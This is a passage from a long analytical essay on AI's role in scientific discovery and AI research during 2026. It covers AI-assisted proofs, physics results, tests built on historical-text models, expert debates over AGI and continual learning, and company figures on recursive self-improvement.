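Some critics also question whether the answers are worth much. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people understanding. A traditional proof lets a reader see why a statement is true without taking anyone's word for it. To do this, it has to be intelligible and contain ideas that mathematicians can discuss and use elsewhere. A computer can check a formal proof even if nobody grasps its ideas, so they think mathematicians may need a new ideal of proof.

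This is a good account of what mathematicians want, and the Riemann proof didn't provide it at first. Alpöge warned that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. But readers can fail to understand a proof even if the person or model that found it had a brilliant idea. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Referees spent years on it but couldn't certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Their difficulty wasn't evidence that Hales lacked ideas. Conversely, a textbook proof can be clear and contain nothing new.

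Experts have to extract a proof's ideas and compare them with earlier ones before they can judge its originality. Extracting them can take less time than the proof's length suggests. OpenAI's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis was 49 pages long, but within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the 49-page proof uses many things people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression is that the proof of the full hypothesis takes a different approach.

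Experts are still extracting the ideas from the full proof. Alpöge has since said he was joking when he put its written length at 250,000 pages, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page explanation with help from three AI systems, but several steps are still missing.

### Proposals that look good until someone tries them

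In most sciences, researchers have to decide whether a proposed idea deserves months of work. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford compared proposals by 49 specialists in language processing with proposals by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each proposal gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the specialists' ideas 4.84. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on a topic were distinct.

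In a 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from both groups. Each spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores fell significantly more for the agent's ideas than for the human ones, and the agent's earlier lead disappeared. The models in these studies are now far out of date, but a proposal can still seem original because nobody has yet discovered why it won't work.

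*InquiTree* (2026) uses published papers to test agents on the process of scientific inquiry. The agents did worse on papers that came out after their training data ended, which the study presents as evidence that they can't yet drive research independently. But training on a paper exposes an agent to its results, so some drop is inevitable. The drop shows that tests based on older papers overstate agents' ability. It is weaker evidence about how well agents handle new problems, since it is based on only 30 papers.

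### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Researchers can test for discovery without waiting years by checking whether a model can reproduce a discovery that people have already made. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as AGI, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version in which a committee of experts picks a past breakthrough and gives the system everything known before it.

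The examiners would know the answer, but the model couldn't have read it, so a success would be very strong evidence of originality. A failure would show much less. El País's *El test de Einstein* (2026) notes that most people are mediocre compared with Einstein, and asks what such a standard implies about them. Choosing the problem is also part of the discovery, and if the examiners ask about gravity, they have already done that for the model.

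Several groups have trained models on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces one, TypewriterLM, and compares it with others on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text ends | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
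| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

A model that does no better than chance on school science is unlikely to discover relativity, even if some of the questions may be unfair to a model trained only on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes how the independent researcher Michael Hla explained the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, to such a model. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics without making sense of the observations. It also failed to find general relativity when Hla gave it Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator.

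The most interesting success so far is much smaller. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) gave a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, to models trained on text from before 1931. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. Even so, the model that wrote the decoder had used the idea of an inverse in a language that was new to it.

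Later knowledge also gets into these models. Scanned books may have wrong dates or modern introductions, and talkie could produce some details of the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to grade talkie's answers during training, which can pass on modern habits. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by training only on answers made up of words from the old source text and a short list of grammatical words. If a model seemed to discover relativity, its makers would have to rule out a leak of later knowledge.

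The shortage of old text is a more basic problem. TypewriterLM's collection has 54 billion tokens, while a modern model may train on 20 trillion, about 370 times as many. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The failures of today's historical models are therefore very weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could discover.

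*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead tests modern models on landmark ideas, presented as puzzles without the usual technical terms. This is cheaper, but a model may still recognise the idea. Unpublished results are a better source of questions. In 2025, biologists at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top suggestion matched what they had found in experiments but not yet published, but the system had access to one of their earlier papers, which contained an important part of the answer.

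### The leap from experience to theory

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that more text wouldn't be enough. He thinks models are good at induction (finding a rule in many examples) and increasingly good at deduction (working out what follows from a rule), but can't invent a new kind of explanation. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he does think they can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease.

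Einstein had very little data to guide him, because Newton's theory worked extremely well apart from a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century. Some astronomers had blamed an unseen planet, Vulcan, and Zahavy expects that a system trained to reduce prediction errors would also have proposed one. Einstein instead imagined a falling person who feels no weight. Zahavy therefore suggests giving AI systems simulated physical worlds where they can have such experiences.

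But Einstein had clues besides data. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. A model could find that contradiction in text. It would still have to invent a theory that resolved it, and Zahavy is right that reducing prediction errors wouldn't automatically produce one. But one historical case isn't enough to support his claim that language models are structurally incapable of inventing such a theory.

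An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues illustrates the weakness Zahavy has in mind. They trained an AI model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different wrong law for each system instead of finding the one they shared, 张 reports. This was a specialised model of orbits, however, and a reasoning model can write down a candidate law and test it on the next system. Mullainathan regards the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as real conceptual progress. He thinks the model that produced it introduced some small new abstractions, though it still drew on ideas in the mathematical literature.

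### Three results in physics

Slow checking makes trial and error much less practical. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is right. If each check takes a second, testing all 1,000 takes 17 minutes, but if each takes a week, testing them one after another takes 19 years. Laboratories can run checks in parallel, but they have to pay for each one.

The physics result that was quickest to check was about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. For decades, physicists had treated one kind of gluon interaction as impossible. Four physicists calculated by hand that it could happen under special conditions, but their expressions for up to six gluons were very complicated. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a simple formula for any number of gluons, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the group then took a week to check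 the calculations and write the paper. NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula* explains that one check used a standard method that builds large interactions from smaller ones.

Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, had picked a problem that he could state clearly but that he and his colleagues hadn't managed to solve. Anthropic (2026) points out that the problem suited the models, which are good at spotting structure in complicated formulas. The main physical discovery was that the interaction isn't zero, and the paper would have been interesting even without the simpler formula.

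GPT-6 Astra played a larger part in a result about the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity. Physicists often put such theories on a grid of points to make them mathematically well defined. For about 50 years, they had trouble doing this with the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Martin Lüscher worked out a simpler case in 1998. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist visiting OpenAI, proposed a way to extend Lüscher's result, and Astra led the detailed proof after several rounds of revision with him and outside experts.

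Peter Woit's blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions* says that Craig had apparently never written about this field before, so the model supplied expertise as well as labour. The paper is 123 pages long and cites only three papers from the past 25 years by others who tried the same extension, so few people are ready to judge it quickly. However, Astra also checked parts of it in Lean. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) quotes Craig as calling it "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

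The most ambitious and most disputed proposal is a paper on quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted it on 25 November 2026 after working with Astra for months and using about 400 million tokens. The paper describes a region of spacetime through the paths of light along its boundary. It obtains a finite answer for a process involving two gravitons (hypothetical particles of gravity), where the usual approximation gives infinity, and recovers a known formula for the entropy of black holes.

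A finite answer to one calculation isn't yet a theory of quantum gravity. iXBT.com's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) reports one critic's objection that the paper assumes physical laws don't depend on the choice of coordinates, a basic symmetry of general relativity, without showing that a consistent theory of this kind can satisfy it. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London said the paper solved none of the serious problems, and Woit dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. Another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, was impressed that calculations that would once have taken years were done in a few months. Oppenheim supports a rival theory, as Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes, but the paper itself states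 that one important step is heuristic and that it covers only empty space.

The paper also predicts nothing that anyone can currently measure. Lean's community certified the Riemann proof within a day, but a proof checker could show only that a theory of gravity is consistent, not that it describes this universe. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) illustrates this with general relativity, which explained Mercury's orbit at once. Physicists had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to test its prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight.

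In 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a model that solved quantum gravity and explained its reasoning would count as AGI. Deutsch thought it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Chandrasekaran's paper doesn't meet that standard, and even a correct version wouldn't settle how much of the credit is his. He describes a division of labour in Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) in which the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter.

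### Has anyone built on a model's questions or concepts?

People chose the questions behind all the best-known AI results of 2026. Strominger, Craig and Chandrasekaran each brought a problem to a model, and OpenAI supplied the open problems that its model attempted in October. This is only weak evidence that models can't choose good questions, because hardly anyone asked them to. The Yau Laboratory Alliance, which eight Chinese institutions launched in October, plans to build specialised models for proposing conjectures as well as proving them.

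There is better evidence that researchers can build on a model's answers. Strominger and his colleagues have already extended the gluon result to gravitons, again with GPT-5.2's help. But that work reuses a result and a method, and was done mostly by the people who produced them. The small abstractions that Mullainathan saw in the unit distance proof are the closest thing to new concepts, and they have had only six months to spread. Joseph Liouville published Galois's main work in 1846, 14 years after Galois died, and mathematicians needed decades more to make full use of groups.

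## Do researchers expect the present approach to be enough?

Experts who have seen the same results disagree about what AI companies still have to invent to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some think more training on more varied tasks will be enough. Others think AGI will require one or two additions, such as continual learning, or an entirely different kind of system. A few influential people say AGI, or even superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), has already arrived.

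### More training, or something added to it

Nathan Lambert clearly believes in the present systems and expects continued scaling to give companies something indistinguishable from human learning. Benoit Schillings of Google DeepMind takes a similar view of programming. In *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (2026), he argues that human-written training data is running short and that models should practise against themselves, as the company's AlphaZero program did with chess and Go. However, the rules of those games always determine who has won. A coding model can run tests, but no quick test can tell a good software architecture from a bad one, and Schillings himself says that architecture and planning remain difficult.

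Patel doubts that anyone can forecast how far RLVR will go. Pretraining improved along smooth curves as companies added computing power, and he knows of no public curve of that quality for RLVR. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who inferred from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning might need a million times more computing power to match the gain from one generation of GPT to the next. Models have improved enormously since then, though no company can have multiplied its computing power by a million. Better methods and larger base models probably supplied much of that improvement, so it doesn't show that RLVR alone scales well.

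Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). In August, he told staff in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that AGI felt close.

Patel also considers continual learning the main missing piece, but he doesn't expect anyone to solve it all at once. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn from its context, and researchers have been improving that ability ever since. He suspects that more gaps will appear once models can learn continually. He says that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. He would have been wrong, which is a good reason to distrust any exact count of the missing pieces, including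 his own.

### A different kind of system

Richard Sutton thinks language models are only about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He thinks a mind perceives, acts, pursues a goal and never stops learning. He says people need the phrase "continual learning" only because the field has grown used to systems that stop learning.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. According to their big world hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's beliefs are approximations that it has to keep correcting. A delivery robot, for example, can't learn every street in advance, and roadworks would soon make its map wrong. This is probably why they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

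Sutton's figure of a quarter is a judgment, not a measurement. The big world hypothesis is a good argument for learning after release, but it doesn't show that the learner can't be a language model. Cursor already updates a language model several times a day. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. A working version would be much stronger evidence than the argument.

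LeCun also wants a different system that learns from the physical world. He contrasts driverless cars with teenagers who learn to drive in 20 hours. Whether a change counts as an addition or a new system depends partly on how the terms are defined. A Google DeepMind report, as described by i-SCOOP, classifies continual learning as an evolution of the current approach and reserves "paradigm shift" for larger changes, such as analog computing or explicit models of the world. By that classification, LeCun is asking for a new paradigm, while much of what Sutton wants could be an extension of the current approach.

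### Has the threshold already been passed?

When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI, according to Business Standard. Days earlier, Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

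OpenAI's figures for Astra don't show that it meets the economic definition of AGI in the company's charter. Business Standard lists scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. Mike Knoop, co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November prompted bolder statements. Elon Musk said it showed that superintelligence had arrived. Hindustan Times reports a fuller argument from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. He thinks that by late 2024, when models mastered the AIME mathematics competition, they already had enough raw intelligence for everyday engineering and business but lacked context and know-how. In his view, the new proof shows that AI's abilities now exceed the intellectual demands of nearly every human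 field.

This assumes that the tasks people find hardest are also the hardest for a model, so a system that can do them can do everything else. Results from the same month contradict this. Models still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Wang could reply that the models failed for lack of context, and he might often be right.

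### Which disagreements are about facts?

Patel also thinks that models lack the context and skills that people pick up at work. But he considers learning them central to intelligence, while Wang considers them practical details. The two could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligent. Their one factual disagreement is about how soon a model can acquire that context without a team of engineers. A company could test this by giving a model a job for six months.

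Musk and LeCun differ mainly over what the word "superintelligence" means. Both can accept that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and that no car can yet drive itself everywhere. LeCun replied that this mix of abilities would be a strange kind of superintelligence. Sutton and Schillings, by contrast, disagree about whether practice on artificial tasks can keep producing new ability. In the experiments with small models, gains usually levelled off without outside information, which supports Sutton, though they lasted much longer where a computer could check every proof.

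Patel also cites AI revenue as evidence that current models can't replace knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Companies would spend trillions on models that could. He rejects the reply that new technology takes time to spread, quoting the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately. A model should fit in even faster, because it could read a company's entire message archive in minutes.

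Low revenue is good evidence that models can't yet replace most office workers, but some of the delay comes from customers, where AI faces objections that a skilled immigrant doesn't. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the head of the logistics company Flexport, who asked a large European firm how it used AI and heard that German works councils prevented its use. Mowshowitz also quotes an estimate that only about half of America's 500 largest companies had adopted AI.

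### Could AI do the missing research itself?

If AI could do AI research, people might not need to work out what the present approach is missing. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. Newman, Khan and colleagues note in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect full automation, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

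Patel doubts this will work, partly because companies are paying to teach models to make PowerPoint slides, a skill an automated AI researcher wouldn't need. He infers that the companies don't expect models to learn such skills by themselves. This inference is weak, because a company that expected to automate research in two years would still want paying customers until then.

His main objection is stronger. He argues that a system that can't learn as a child does is unlikely to invent one that can. But researchers can create abilities they don't have, as programmers did when they built chess programs that play far better than they do. An automated researcher does, however, need to judge which experiments are worth running and when to give up on an idea.

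AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of this judgment, in which researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with computing power and six days to write their own papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

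The two agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments without help. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They rarely backed out of dead ends, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats. Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000 budget for using AI models.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test can't show what the leading models of December 2026 would do.

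Anthropic has tested a smaller part of the same skill. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is clear progress, but choosing one good step is easier than realising after three days that a whole project should stop.

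### How much AI research does AI already do?

Three leading companies published figures in the autumn of 2026, but each counted something different:

| Company | What it counted | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| Google DeepMind | Share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent | 7.5% (April) | 11.9% (September) |
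| OpenAI | Estimated success of agents working alone on research tasks that take people two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |

Anthropic used its own models to rate records of its work, including Slack messages, on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use on its own. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" at level 4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction under a person's supervision. Claude didn't reach level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured. Models may be biased when they rate their own contribution, and AI's share of the work doesn't show how much faster the work gets done.

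A simple formula shows why. Suppose agents take over a share f of the work and do it s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If f, the agents' share of the work, is 26%, the speed-up can't exceed 1/0.74, or about 1.35, even if the agents finish their share instantly. If f is 90% and the agents are ten times as fast, the speed-up is about 5.3. Anthropic's speed-up could exceed 1.35 because Claude also helps with most of the work it doesn't lead, but the figure makes the company's other statements easier to understand. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had warned in a filing for a share sale that it might "imminently"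 meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that this finding drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists and on records of code changes. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

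Google DeepMind also combined 92 tests into an index of how good its models are. Since April, the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, up from 0.091 before. This 30% increase wasn't statistically significant, so it could reflect either chance or a real acceleration. The lab attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads the lab, instead called RSI a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed since September, or AI may have sped up parts of the work without yet producing a reliable change in the index. Executives also have a financial reason to stress RSI. Jasjeet Sekhon, the lab's strategy chief, called it a "key part of the investment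 thesis" for the industry's spending, according to Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*.

Agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company warns that part of the overall rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give the agents.

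OpenAI also asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind its latest models. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people with every idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections, but they are more relevant to the missing research than the amount of code is. They suggest that by November AI had begun to contribute ideas, at least in pretraining.

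### What surveys have found

The best-known survey on this question is now out of date. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. In results published in March 2025, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Someone who thought a larger model with a good memory would be enough could have answered either way, depending on whether they counted memory as part of current approaches.

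Wording made an even larger difference in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should have been close. Surveys like this show how uncertain researchers are, but they aren't useful for predicting a date.

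More recent evidence of what researchers expect comes mostly from company staff. According to the Russian report on Google, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October 2026 that they expected full recursive self-improvement (RSI) to begin within three to 12 months. These employees see unreleased models before anyone else, but they have also chosen to work on this approach and may profit from its success.

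### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In December 2025, Patel predicted that in 2026 a leading company would probably release something it called continual learning, and that human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years. Cursor's frequently updated models are progress toward this, but Cursor isn't one of the leading companies he had in mind. In June 2026, Patel still described learning on the job as the next big breakthrough. Sholto Douglas was less cautious and predicted that continual learning would be solved in 2026, but on the evidence so far it hasn't been.

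Patel's forecast of AI revenue was probably too cautious. He expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). Patel had also written that models become more impressive at the speed optimists predict but more useful at the speed sceptics predict. The rise in revenue suggests that his claim about usefulness is becoming less accurate.

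In autumn 2025, OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, and it announced that, by its own assessment, it had succeeded. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the standard as carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In October, OpenAI's agents working alone still succeeded at only 35% of tasks that take people four to eight hours, so the intern needed a good deal of supervision.

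The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, told an NDTV conference in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, so his forecast can be checked at about the same time. Patel's bet that demand for software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026 can also be checked that year.
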